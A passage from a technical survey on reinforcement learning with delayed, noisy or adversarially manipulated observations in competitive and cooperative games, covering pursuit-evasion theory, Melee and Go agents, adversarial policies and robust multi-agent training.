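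Under the ship's optimal strategy, the bomber never reaches a moment when its chance of hitting is greater than the game's value. The game starts afresh after each move while the bomber holds its bomb, so the bomber can still expect at least the value by playing on. If better shots did come up, a bomber that took them and otherwise played on would average more than the value, which is impossible. The value can therefore serve as p in the argument, and it is 0.382. *On Two-Move Prediction Games* (Ling, 1974) derives the same figure from a more general game, in which a predictor watches a sequence and bets on its next two terms.

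Isaacs (1955) posed the problem for a marksman whose information about the target is late, and found that the bomber has no optimal strategy, because for any strategy it uses, another guarantees a slightly higher chance of a hit. Part of the bomber's advantage comes from choosing when to drop the bomb. If it had to drop the bomb immediately, the ship could toss a fair coin for its first move and repeat that move with probability 2/3, which would put it in each of the three cells with probability 1/3. But the ship can't maintain these odds at every moment. If it alternates between the fair coin and the 2/3 rule, a bomber that waits one step can hit it half the time by aiming at the middle cell.

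A two-step lag therefore reduces the value of the game for the bomber by 0.618, where 1 is a certain hit, and no training can recover this loss. Against a ship that always sails to the right, the same lag doesn't reduce the bomber's chance of a hit at all. A bomber trained against one particular ship would lose an amount between these two, but only until the ship changed its behaviour. For example, if the ship keeps its direction 80 per cent of the time, the bomber's best reply is always to aim two cells ahead, which hits 64 per cent of the time. If the ship then learned to turn at every step, the bomber would never hit it until the bomber learned to aim at the middle.

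### Longer lags and lags on both sides

After a lag of n steps, the ship could be in any of n + 1 cells, so a bomber that picks one of them at random hits with probability 1/(n + 1). The value of the game is therefore at least 1/(n + 1). Any fixed rule for the ship gives an upper bound. The following table, calculated from the rules of the game, compares choosing each move by a fair coin flip with the best rule that keeps the ship's direction with a constant probability.

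| Lag | Bomber picks a cell at random | Best shot against fair coins | Best shot against a ship that keeps its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 (x = 0.50) |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 (x = 0.62) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.30 (x = 0.67) |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.24 (x = 0.70) |

At lags of three or more, evasion rules with a longer memory may keep the bomber's chance of a hit below the values in the last column. *An Introduction to Evasion Games* (Washburn, 1971) surveys work on these games, adds results for a lag of four, and gives formulas for a limit that the evader can enforce as the lag grows.

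In most contests both players have late information. In one small example, two players with delayed information move a counter around three nodes labelled +1, +2 and −3. Ferguson and Shapley prove in *Gleason's Game* that no strategy with a limited memory of past moves can be optimal in this game, although they also find optimal strategies of a simple form. A policy that receives only a fixed number of recent observations and actions therefore can't play it perfectly, however well it is trained.

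### Reaction time in a fighting game

Reaction time matters for the same reason when people play against machines. The 2001 fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* shows 60 frames a second. A person needs about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames, to react to something on the screen, and roughly 12 frames at best. If an attack takes 15 frames to land, a program that reacts in two frames still has 13 frames to respond. A person has none left and has to anticipate the attack, as the bomber has to anticipate the ship.

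*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent trained with a reaction time of two frames, or 33 milliseconds. It read the position, speed and current move of both characters from the game's memory, and chose among 54 controller inputs 30 times a second. It earned 1 point for knocking the opponent out, lost 1 for being knocked out, and received small amounts for damage. It trained for two weeks against older copies of itself, always as the character Captain Falcon and on the same stage.

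At two tournaments, the agent outscored all ten players in the published results, who were ranked between 16th and 70th. It made 65 knockouts and suffered 36. Each series had only 5 to 20 knockouts, and the published table contains only some of the results. Captain Falcon is poorly suited to exploiting fast reactions because his attacks take about 15 frames to become active. Other popular characters have attacks that take half as long, and a few that become active on the next frame.

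Fast reactions didn't protect the agent from unfamiliar behaviour. When one player crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect that it had never encountered this tactic because it trained against copies of itself. When they trained six networks for six different characters against each other, the weakness did not reappear.

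The agents coped less well with delay. To handle a delay of k frames, the network received the last k + 1 frames and the actions taken on them. This produced fairly strong agents at delays of two and four frames, but performance fell sharply at around 6 to 10 frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still shorter than human reaction time. Firoiu and colleagues thought that delay hurt training as well as play, because a longer gap between an action and its reward makes it harder to learn which actions were good. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, part of the drop in performance was avoidable.

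### Prediction at human speed

In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) set out to give their agents human reaction times. Each chosen action entered a queue and reached the game d agent steps later, and the policy received the contents of the queue along with the current state. They trained the agents with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

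The first experiments measured the effect of delay on six Atari games. Each agent trained for 200 million frames with a delay of 0 to 5 steps, where one step lasted four frames, so the longest delay was a third of a second. Longer delays significantly lowered scores on five of the games and gave slightly mixed results on Ms. Pac-Man. These games have no adapting opponent and very little randomness, and the policy knew all its pending actions, so most of the drop in score probably came from poor learning. Melee agents trained for a day against the game's own computer player also learned much more slowly and earned lower final rewards as the delay rose from 0 to 250 milliseconds.

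Melee is hard to play without knowing the current state because small differences matter. Each character is in one of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a hit, and the best action depends heavily on which one. A few units of distance also decide whether an attack connects.

The remedy was a learned model that works through the queued actions one at a time, as delayed SAC does, to predict the state in which the new action will take effect. From each state s it computes

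next state = F × (s + D) + (1 − F) × N

D is a small change to the old state, N is a new state, and F is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that mix the two. D suits gradual changes such as movement, and N allows abrupt ones such as a switch from running to being stunned. In training, Firoiu and colleagues compared each prediction with the state that followed. They also counted only rewards that came after an action had taken effect, which deals with the separation of actions and rewards that they had suspected a year earlier.

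Against the game's own computer player, prediction made the results slightly worse. That opponent is mostly deterministic and easy to exploit, and the prediction model slows down both play and training. Prediction helped when the agents trained against each other. At a delay of four steps of three frames each, or 200 milliseconds, an agent that predicted all four steps clearly beat one that predicted two and one that predicted none.

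The last test was against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. Each agent step now lasted two frames, and the first player to score four knockouts won the game.

| Delay | Steps predicted | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (233 ms) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

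The agent with prediction did better at the shorter delay despite having trained for less than half as long. But if both agents had been equally strong, all three wins would still have gone to the one with prediction about 15 per cent of the time. We can't learn anything about the extra step of delay from the difference between 3–5 and 2–5. The self-play result is better evidence that prediction helps, and the matches mainly show that the agents could win some games against a strong professional at roughly human speed.

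The results from the two years can't establish whether the 2017 agent won because of its fast reactions. Slower agents lost to a player ranked in the middle of those the 2017 agent had beaten, but the algorithms, training times and opponents also differed, and one test counted knockouts while the other counted whole games.

The model also had a weakness that the ship would exploit, because it treated the opponent as part of the environment and predicted each component of the state separately. If an opponent was equally likely to roll left or right, the model predicted a position in the middle, as other single predictions do. It could give each roll a probability of one half, but it couldn't link the left-hand position to the left-hand roll. Firoiu and colleagues proposed a model that takes both players' actions as input, so that a program could reason about what the opponent might choose.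 They also wanted to predict beyond the queue to plan ahead, but computation was already a limit, and at a delay of nine steps the agent could no longer keep up with the game.

An agent with the same reaction time as a human player can still have other advantages. If it acts on every second frame, it makes 1,800 decisions a minute, whereas top players of the strategy game StarCraft rarely exceed 400 actions. It also reads exact positions from the game's memory.

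### Games in which every player has a delay

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments*, extend state augmentation to several players. In their delay-aware Markov game, the actions of player i take effect kᵢ steps late, and the enlarged state is

x = (s, queue of player 1, …, queue of player N)

where the queue of player i holds its kᵢ pending actions. They prove that any set of policies produces the same sequence of states and rewards in this enlarged game as in the original game with delays. As with a single player, the Markov property returns.

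The Markov property returns only for an observer who can see every player's queue of pending actions. Each player knows its own queue but not its opponent's, so the game remains partially observable to each player.

Chen and colleagues work around this by training with a critic that receives the observations and queues of all players, while each policy receives only its own. In the one competitive experiment, three predators chased a faster prey around two obstacles, and all four had the same delay. The table shows how often the predators touched the prey in an episode of 25 steps of 0.2 seconds each. Delay-aware players received their own queue as input, and all players in the table trained with this kind of critic.

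| Delay | Neither side delay-aware | Only predators | Only prey | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 10.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.4 s | 9.5 | 14.2 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| 0.6 s | 8.8 | 16.0 | 6.9 | 9.6 |

At a delay of 0.6 seconds, predators that knew their own queue made 7.2 more touches than those that didn't when the prey ignored the delay, but only 2.7 more when the prey allowed for it. When both sides improved, the number of touches was close to the number when neither did, given a standard deviation of about 2 between episodes. A gain measured against a weak opponent thus overstates what a method would achieve once the opponent also adopts it.

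The experiment doesn't show how much the delay itself hurt performance, because it includes no game without delay and none in which only one side had a delay. Also, no prey was trained specifically to exploit the finished predators, so a well-prepared opponent might do better against them than the prey in the table did.

The other tests in the work were cooperative. In one, four cars had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, cars that ignored the delay succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, while delay-aware cars learned to cross without crashing. Being predictable helps cars avoid each other but makes prey easier to catch, so this success doesn't carry over to a contest.

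### When late observations and late actions are the same problem

The Melee and predator experiments delayed actions rather than observations. Chen and colleagues justified this with the known result that action delays and observation delays are equivalent for a single player. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) object that the original proof does not automatically cover several players who decide separately. They give a new proof for teams with a common reward.

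Their argument applies the single-player reasoning to each member of the team. When a player chooses the action that takes effect at time t, either kind of delay leaves it with its observations up to t − k and its own actions up to t − 1. The same policies are therefore possible and lead to the same distribution of play. Observation and action delays also add up, as they do for a single player. The proof requires several conditions:

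- The delays are constant, and queued actions take effect in order.
- Each player decides from its own history alone.
- No player can see another's queued actions.
- A player with late actions may fill its queue before the start, using the same information that a player with late observations would have.

If the last condition fails, late actions are worse, because the player is idle until its first action arrives. In a grid game where two agents had to reach their targets and one had a three-step delay, this idle time lowered the final return from −1 to −4.

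The two problems can also differ in training even when the best policies correspond. A standard learning rule credits each action with the reward that comes next, which is wrong if the action hasn't taken effect yet. Sintes and colleagues restored the learning speed in their grid game by storing each decision until its own reward arrived. When they made the agents block each other's way, the results differed again. An agent's position then also depended on its partner's actions, so the agent could no longer predict it from the late observation and its own recent actions alone.

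The proof and experiments cover only cooperative tasks. Sintes and colleagues expect the equivalence to hold in competitive games but do not prove it. Extending the proof looks straightforward for policies that stay fixed. The construction translates each player's policy separately, so every pairing of policies produces the same play, and therefore the same payoffs, under either kind of delay.

The condition that queues are hidden is the one most likely to fail against an opponent. In the ship and bomber game, a bomber whose information is two steps old can hit with a probability close to 0.382. So can a bomber whose bomb takes two steps to fall, provided that the ship can't see the bomb. If the ship can see it, the ship only has to avoid the cell below, and the bomber never hits. A fencing robot whose arm visibly starts to move before the thrust has the same disadvantage, whereas late observations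 alone would not reveal its intention.

### Adding an estimator to a finished policy

Retraining a policy for every possible delay takes a lot of time, and sometimes the designer can't change the policy at all. *Decoupled Delay Compensation* (Mednikov and Gal, 2026) therefore places an estimator between the late messages and a policy trained without delay. The method is designed for teams in which each agent sees its own situation immediately, but messages from the others arrive late or get lost.

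A recurrent network learns from play without delay how each agent's reported state usually changes from one step to the next. During use, whenever a message arrives, the estimator corrects its estimate of the teammate's state with a Kalman filter, then runs the network forward from the message's time stamp to the present. If no message arrives, it keeps predicting. The policy receives this estimate in place of the delayed state and needs no changes.

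In a two-legged walking task where several agents control one body, the policy with the estimator kept walking over a much wider range of delays than the policy without it, which collapsed at the shortest delays. The recursive correction helped most when the messages were also noisy. On two tasks with moving particles, the results were comparable to those of Rainbow Delay Compensation, a method that builds the correction into training.

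Prediction errors were highest on the same two tasks, Tag (in which agents try to intercept a prey) and Spread (a cooperative task). Mednikov and Gal also report slightly lower returns on Tag. They attribute the prediction errors partly to the agents' intentions, which the network can't infer from their positions and speeds. More training data would not remove this uncertainty if the prey chose its turns at random.

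The network learns how the other agents moved during training, so a prey could deliberately make its predictions wrong by changing its habits. The estimator also passes only its single best guess to the policy. Because the policy was trained on exact states, it acts as if that guess were certain, so the bomber always aims at the same predicted cell. The tests included no opponent that had trained against the estimator.

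## Noisy and manipulated observations in games with several players

Noise in one player's sensor also changes how the other player should move. For example, an evader that knows where the pursuer's camera is weak can go there more often. The harm from noise therefore depends on how well the opponent responds to it.

### What better information is worth

In a zero-sum game, better private information never lowers the payoff that a player can guarantee. Let u(π₁, π₂) be the pursuer's expected payoff when it follows strategy π₁ and the evader follows π₂. The value of the game is

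V = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u(π₁, π₂)

A more accurate sensor cannot lower the game's value to the pursuer, because the pursuer can ignore the extra information and still use every strategy it had before. This holds even if the evader knows about the new sensor, as long as the evader's own information stays the same. By the same argument, adding noise to the pursuer's sensor alone cannot raise the value. If noise affects both players, the value can rise or fall.

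In this example, an evader hides behind the left or the right door and the pursuer opens one of them. A camera watches the left door and raises an alarm with probability d if the evader is there. It never raises a false alarm. The pursuer opens the left door after an alarm, and otherwise opens it with probability r. The pursuer then catches an evader on the left with probability d + (1 − d)r and one on the right with probability 1 − r. The two probabilities are equal at r = (1 − d)/(2 − d), which gives the game a value of 1/(2 − d). The value rises from 0.5 without a camera to 0.56 at d = 0.2 and 1 at d = 1.

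The evader's best strategy is to hide behind the watched door slightly more often than the other, 56 per cent of the time at d = 0.2, because the pursuers have more reason to suspect the other door when the camera reports nothing. The table shows how often three pursuers catch the evader at this value of d.

| Pursuer | Evader tosses a coin | Evader uses its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Has no camera and tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
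| Opens the right door unless the alarm sounds | 60% | 20% |
| Opens the left door 44% of the time when the camera is silent | 56% | 56% |

Training against a coin-tossing evader would produce the pursuer in the second row. An adaptive evader hides on the left every time and escapes in 80 per cent of games, so this pursuer does worse with its camera than a pursuer without one. Better information raises the payoff a player can guarantee, but a policy that learned to use that information against one opponent may guarantee less than before.

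Games that are not zero-sum lack this protection, and new information can leave a player worse off even if the player makes the best use of it. Suppose a used drone is equally likely to be sound or broken, and its price is fixed at 50. A sound drone is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, while a broken one is worth 0 to the owner and 20 to the buyer. If neither knows the drone's condition, they trade, because on average it is worth 40 to the owner and 60 to the buyer, and each gains 10.

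Now the owner inspects the drone, and the buyer knows this. The owner would keep a sound drone and sell only a broken one, so the buyer refuses to pay 50. The owner is left with a drone worth 40 on average, 10 less than the sale would have brought. The owner could promise to ignore the inspection, but the buyer would have no reason to believe the promise. If the inspection were secret, the buyer would still agree to the price and the owner would average 65, so the harm comes entirely from the buyer's response. In a zero-sum game the opponent also responds to the player's extra information, but it cannot push the player below what the player could guarantee without that information.

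### Markov games with manipulated observations

*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) extends the SA-MDP to several agents. In the resulting state-adversarial Markov game, each agent has its own attacker, which sees the true state and shows the agent another state from a permitted set. Two agents may therefore be shown contradictory states at the same time. All agents share one reward, which they try to maximize and the attackers try to minimize.

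If the agents' policies stay fixed, a strongest set of attackers always exists, for the same reason as with a single agent. If the attackers' rules stay fixed instead, the agents face a decentralized POMDP, the standard model of a team whose members each have their own observations. When both sides can change, Han and colleagues show that two familiar kinds of solution need not exist:

- A totally optimal policy would have the highest worst-case return from every state.
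- A robust total Nash equilibrium would be a set of policies and attack rules in which, from every state, no agent could gain and no attacker could do more damage by changing its own behaviour alone.

The earlier game with three states in a ring gives a short proof of both results for a single agent. No memoryless policy in that game is best from every state, so a totally optimal policy does not exist. Suppose nevertheless that policy π\* and attack χ\* form an equilibrium. For any other policy π and any starting state, the returns V satisfy

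min over χ of V(π, χ) ≤ V(π, χ\*) ≤ V(π\*, χ\*) = min over χ of V(π\*, χ)

The second step holds because the agent cannot gain by switching from π\* to another policy, and the last step holds because the attacker cannot do more damage than χ\* does. π\* would then have the highest worst-case return from every state, which is impossible in this game.

Han and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal, the robust agent policy, which maximizes the worst-case return averaged over the possible starting states. They prove that such a policy exists if there are finitely many states and actions. The policy depends on how likely the game is to start in each state. If the three-state game is equally likely to start in any state, the best memoryless policy is to always stay, which averages 66.7, but its return is zero if the game always starts in S1.

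The negative results also depend on restricting policies to be memoryless. If a game between one agent and one attacker has a fixed length and finitely many states, and both players can randomize and remember everything they have observed, the classical minimax theorem guarantees that the game has a value. Missing equilibria are therefore less of an obstacle for recurrent policies than the negative results suggest, though training may still fail to find an equilibrium.

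In 2023 Sihong He and colleagues studied a related model, the Markov game with state perturbation adversaries. Han and colleagues report that He's group proved that a Nash equilibrium exists if each attacker's rule is a bijection, so that the attacker never shows the same observation in two different states. Such an attack only relabels the states, and an agent that knew the rule could work out the true state. Han and colleagues prove that under a fixed rule of this kind the game is an ordinary Markov game. The assumption excludes the most damaging attacks, which make states with different best actions look the same. In the three-state game, for instance, the attacker wins by showing S1 in both S2 and S3.

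### Pursuit with imperfect sensors

Horák and Bošanský (2016), in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*, analyze a pursuer that controls one or more units on a graph and cannot see the evader at all. The evader sees where these units are but not where they will move next, because both sides move at the same time. The pursuer receives a reward of γᵗ for catching the evader after t rounds. In practice, a pursuer seldom knows how much the evader can see, but a strategy that works against this well-informed evader works at least as well against one that sees less.

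The pursuer has only a belief about the evader's position. How this belief changes depends on the evader's strategy, unlike in a POMDP, so the algorithm has to find both players' best next moves together. It starts with a game of zero rounds and uses the solution for t − 1 rounds to solve the game of t rounds. Horák and Bošanský prove that the error after t rounds is at most γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, the error is at most 0.01 after about 90 rounds.

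The method is practical because the value is a convex function of the pursuer's belief about the evader's position. For a fixed pursuer strategy, the evader knows its own position and picks the best escape from there, so each starting position has one expected payoff. The pursuer's overall payoff is the average of these payoffs weighted by its belief, so it is linear in the belief. The pursuer chooses the best of finitely many strategies, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex.

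Convexity also reflects the value of information. In the earlier guessing game with two doors, a pursuer that immediately opens the more likely door succeeds with probability max(b, 1 − b), where b is the probability it assigns to the left door. This function is V-shaped, with its minimum at b = 1/2. A sensor that reveals the correct door moves b from 1/2 to 0 or 1, which raises the probability of success from 1/2 to 1.

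In other games, seeing the evader does not help the pursuer. If both players can move to any of three vertices in every round, a pursuer that picks one at random catches the evader with probability 1/3 per round. Knowing the evader's current position would not improve these odds, because that position does not limit where the evader can go next.

Sensors on real vehicles give partial information, and how much they give depends on where the vehicle points them. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* studies aerial tag between drones whose cameras face the direction of flight. Each drone's error in locating its opponent grows as the opponent moves out of view, so a drone may have to turn away from its best course to see its opponent. An "active" planner accounts for future observations when choosing its path, while a "passive" planner plans as if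 there will be none. The table gives the pursuer's average cost, which grows with the distance between the drones, over 20 games for each pairing of planners.

| | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive evader | 12.58 | 9.97 |
| Active evader | 13.97 | 12.98 |

Against a passive evader, active planning reduced the pursuer's cost by 21 per cent. When both sides planned actively, the cost was about the same as when neither did, much as in the predator and prey experiment with delayed actions. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.9, so 20 games are too few to measure these differences well. In a version with obstacles that block the view, active planning made the evader slightly worse off. The paper's explanation is that the evader's strategy needed a longer memory than the planner's six steps. The experiments did not vary the quality of the cameras, so they measure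 the benefit of seeking information, but not the harm from noise.

*Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) does show noise leading to worse performance, in a game between two spacecraft in low orbit. The physics is linear, so equations give the players' best responses without reinforcement learning. Each spacecraft knows its own state exactly but measures the relative position with a typical error of 10 metres in each direction. Random disturbances also push both craft. The pursuer's penalty grows with the squared distance, the squared relative speed and its own fuel use, and the evader also pays a penalty for using fuel.

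The average cost rose from 38.47 when both sides had exact information to 104.52, or 2.7 times as much, when both had noisy measurements. Little of this increase came from the evader's steering. If the evader did not steer, the pursuer's cost would still be 97.40 with noisy measurements, and it could not exceed 38.47 with exact ones. Noise therefore adds at least 59 points against a passive evader and 66 against an active one. The evader had little effect because its fuel penalty was ten times the pursuer's. If that penalty fell below 9.2, the evader could drive the cost up without limit.

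| Pursuer's equipment | Evader does not steer | Evader steers | Evader's fuel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the evader's | 97.40 | 104.52 | 10 |
| Typical error of 37 m instead of 10 m in one direction | 147.43 | 158.74 | 22 |
| Thrust half as effective in one direction | 147.53 | 163.28 | 22 |

The evader's fuel penalty differs between the first row and the other two, so only the costs against an evader that does not steer, where the penalty plays no role, are comparable across all three rows. These costs rise by 51 per cent when the sensor becomes 3.7 times as noisy in one direction. Halving the effect of the pursuer's thrust in that direction raises them by almost exactly the same amount.

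Guan and colleagues also let the evader jam the pursuer's sensor by adding a signal to its position readings. Jamming raised the cost only from 98.03 to 98.52 for a pursuer with equipment as good as the evader's, and from 253.37 to 256.65 for one with half the thrust effect and a typical error of 45 metres in one direction. The effects are small partly because, in this model, the evader is penalised for jamming, the pursuer knows exactly how the jammer works, and the jamming signal contains no deliberate randomness. A jammer that the pursuer did not know about could do more harm.

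When both players have noisy information, each also has to estimate what the other believes. The pursuer's first strategy estimates the four numbers that describe the relative motion. The evader's best reply estimates those four numbers and the pursuer's four estimates. The pursuer's next reply has to estimate the four true values and the evader's eight estimates. In principle the list grows without end, but in this game the extra estimates soon stopped mattering. The cost was 107.54 after the first round of replies and 104.52 after the eighth. Guan and colleagues have no general proof that such replies converge.

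### How an opponent can mislead a policy by its behaviour

An opponent usually cannot alter the numbers that reach a policy, but it can influence what the policy sees by how it moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is enough to defeat a strong player. The observations in their experiments were accurate, so they were not perturbed in the sense used in this field.

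The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each received the positions and speeds of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The games included a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it.

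Gleave and colleagues kept the victim's policy fixed, which turns the attacker's problem into an ordinary MDP. They trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. The attacker received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It could play against the victim without limit but had no access to the victim's network.

In You Shall Not Pass, the trained attacker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo the attacker would lose by falling, so it knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best normal opponent.

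Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attacking blocker won by affecting what the runner saw. They replaced the blocker's true position in the "masked" runner's observations with the same typical starting position throughout. The table shows how often each runner lost.

| Runner | Against a normal blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | about 1% |

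Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner almost immune to this attacker but increased its losses to a normal blocker by 31 percentage points. Against a mixture of the two blockers, the masked runner wins more often than the unmasked one if the attacker makes up at least 27 per cent of opponents. The trend was similar in the other games.

Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an ideal reasoner, whom more information never harms. The runner resembles the pursuer with the camera that always opened the right door when the alarm was silent. It had learned to use the blocker's position in a way that worked against its training opponents, and a different opponent exploited this. The loss can be removed, since the runner receives everything it needs to win. Masking is still a poor remedy because it removes useful information along with the harmful reaction. Gleave and colleagues also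 used the same attacker against both runners, so an attacker trained against the masked runner might find another weakness.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not defeat the runner, since blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during play against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activity was least likely when the victim faced the attacker, but only slightly more likely when it faced a random opponent. The attacker must therefore have found particular postures to which the victim responded badly.

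The attack worked less well in a version of sumo between four-legged robots, where the opponent's joints contributed 15 numbers to the observation instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues think this supports the idea that larger inputs make a policy easier to attack. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut its losses to that attacker from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Mixing both kinds of opponent in training largely avoided this, although the normal blocker then won 57 per cent of games instead of 48. When Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, but did so by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. The extra training seems to have removed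 the runner's weakness to misleading postures but not its weakness to physical obstruction.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The simulated runners were of modest strength, but a trained adversary can also beat a much stronger player that has complete information. Go is a good test of this because both players see the whole board, without noise, delay or tampering. Starting in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

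The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. The attack also works against other strong programs, and a skilled human player learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

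KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues examined this defence and two others. One alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo against them, much as ATLA does with attacks on observations. The other replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

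KataGo's losses show that a policy can be beaten even when its observations are exact. KataGo could in principle avoid all of these losses, because nothing about the position is hidden, but repeated training against the attack has not eliminated them. Self-play seldom produced positions with such rings of stones, so KataGo learned little about them and misjudged them, and searching through future moves could not make up for the error.

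The score of an exact-state policy against familiar opponents can therefore greatly overstate what it can guarantee, even before any fault in its observations.

### Attacks on cooperating teams

Most recent work on observation attacks with several agents concerns teams. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine training methods in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on the team sees only its surroundings and chooses its own actions, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. All nine methods build on QMIX, which trains the units together by combining their individual value estimates into one for the team.

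The new attack tries to break up the team's cooperation. It divides the units into two groups and estimates how strongly each component of a unit's observation depends on the other group's actions. It then sets the most dependent components to zero, which in effect makes the two groups invisible to each other. It also sometimes replaces a unit's action with the one least related to the other group's actions, often a retreat. IBAL, the corresponding training method, exposes the team to this attack with new groups in every episode.

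The table shows the percentage of battles won in a scenario with five units on each side. The gradient attack changes one randomly chosen unit's observation at each step by up to 0.1 per component. Wolfpack, a 2025 attack, first replaces the actions of one unit, then those of the units that respond.

| Training | No attack | Gradient attack on observations | Wolfpack attack on actions | Interaction-breaking attack |
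|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without attacks | 97.6 | 58.3 | 39.2 | 3.1 |
| Random observation noise | 98.2 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 5.2 |
| Smoothness penalty (ERNIE) | 97.6 | 74.7 | 49.2 | 4.2 |
| Learned observation attacker (ATLA) | 96.6 | 89.7 | 53.1 | 9.4 |
| Gradient attack | 96.5 | 95.7 | 61.4 | 6.2 |
| Wolfpack attack | 98.9 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 13.5 |
| Interaction-breaking attack (IBAL) | 99.5 | 89.8 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

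Training with random noise recovered 79 per cent of the loss that the gradient attack caused, as much as training against the learned attacker and more than training with the smoothness penalty. None of the methods noticeably lowered the win rate when there was no attack. Against each of the three attacks, the team that had trained against it did best. IBAL was the only method that withstood the interaction-breaking attack, but it was also the only one trained against it.

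The last column also provides little evidence about the effect of altered observations, because in this scenario the attack isolates at most one unit and, according to the published settings, replaces that unit's action at every step. The team in effect fights with one unit working against it, regardless of what the units observe. The gradient attack is the only test in the table that alters observations alone. Lee and colleagues report no tests in which an attacker was trained by reinforcement learning against the finished teams.

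Lee and colleagues also compared ways of disturbing observations in training. They trained versions of IBAL with different attacks on the same observation components, then tested each version with one unit removed from its team of eight. The version trained with these components set to zero won 88 per cent of battles, compared with 78 per cent for the version trained with Gaussian noise and 39 per cent for the version trained with gradient attacks. Training with missing information thus prepared the team better for a missing teammate than training with wrong information did. In recordings of the battles, healthy units moved forward to shield a weakened one, which units trained without attacks rarely did.

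Results for teams may not carry over to players who compete against each other, partly because teammates share a goal and can cover for a unit that misreads the situation. An opponent gains from the same mistake and will try to provoke it again.

The enemy in these battles does not learn, so the team's problem is a decentralized POMDP with a fixed environment. In a contest between two learning teams, one side could change its tactics to exploit errors in the other's observations, as the evader did when it moved behind the watched door.

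## Learning with exact information in order to play with noisy information

A policy that will play on noisy or partial observations cannot take the simulator's exact state as input, because it will not have that state in a real contest. The training program can still use the exact state to help score the policy's actions, or it can train a second policy that takes the exact state as input and have the first policy copy it.

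### A critic with the exact state

The critic in actor-critic methods such as PPO and SAC estimates returns and works only during training, so it may use information that the policy will lack. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced this "asymmetric" actor-critic in 2017 for robots that work from camera images. It works as follows:

1. The policy plays in simulation on its noisy observations alone, while the simulator also records the exact states.
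2. The critic learns to predict the return from those states.
3. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the program makes the policy more likely to choose it after similar observations. If it turns out worse, the program makes it less likely.
4. After training, the designer discards the critic and runs the policy on its sensors.

BPQL and the hindsight critics described earlier apply the same idea to late observations.

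*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that a critic can estimate values wrongly if it receives only the exact state. In Heaven-Hell, one of the paper's test games, the player reaches a fork between heaven and hell, and can learn which side is heaven only by visiting a priest elsewhere on the map. Suppose heaven gives a reward of 1 and hell a reward of −1. At the fork, a player who has visited the priest can expect 1, while a player who has to guess can expect 0. The state of the game is the same in both cases, so the critic gives both players the same value. The visit then seems to gain nothing, and the policy has no reason to learn it.

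The remedy is to give the critic the history h of observations and actions as well as the state s. The history determines how the policy will behave, and the state determines how the game will respond. Baisero and Amato prove that

V(h) = average of V(h, s) over the states s that fit h

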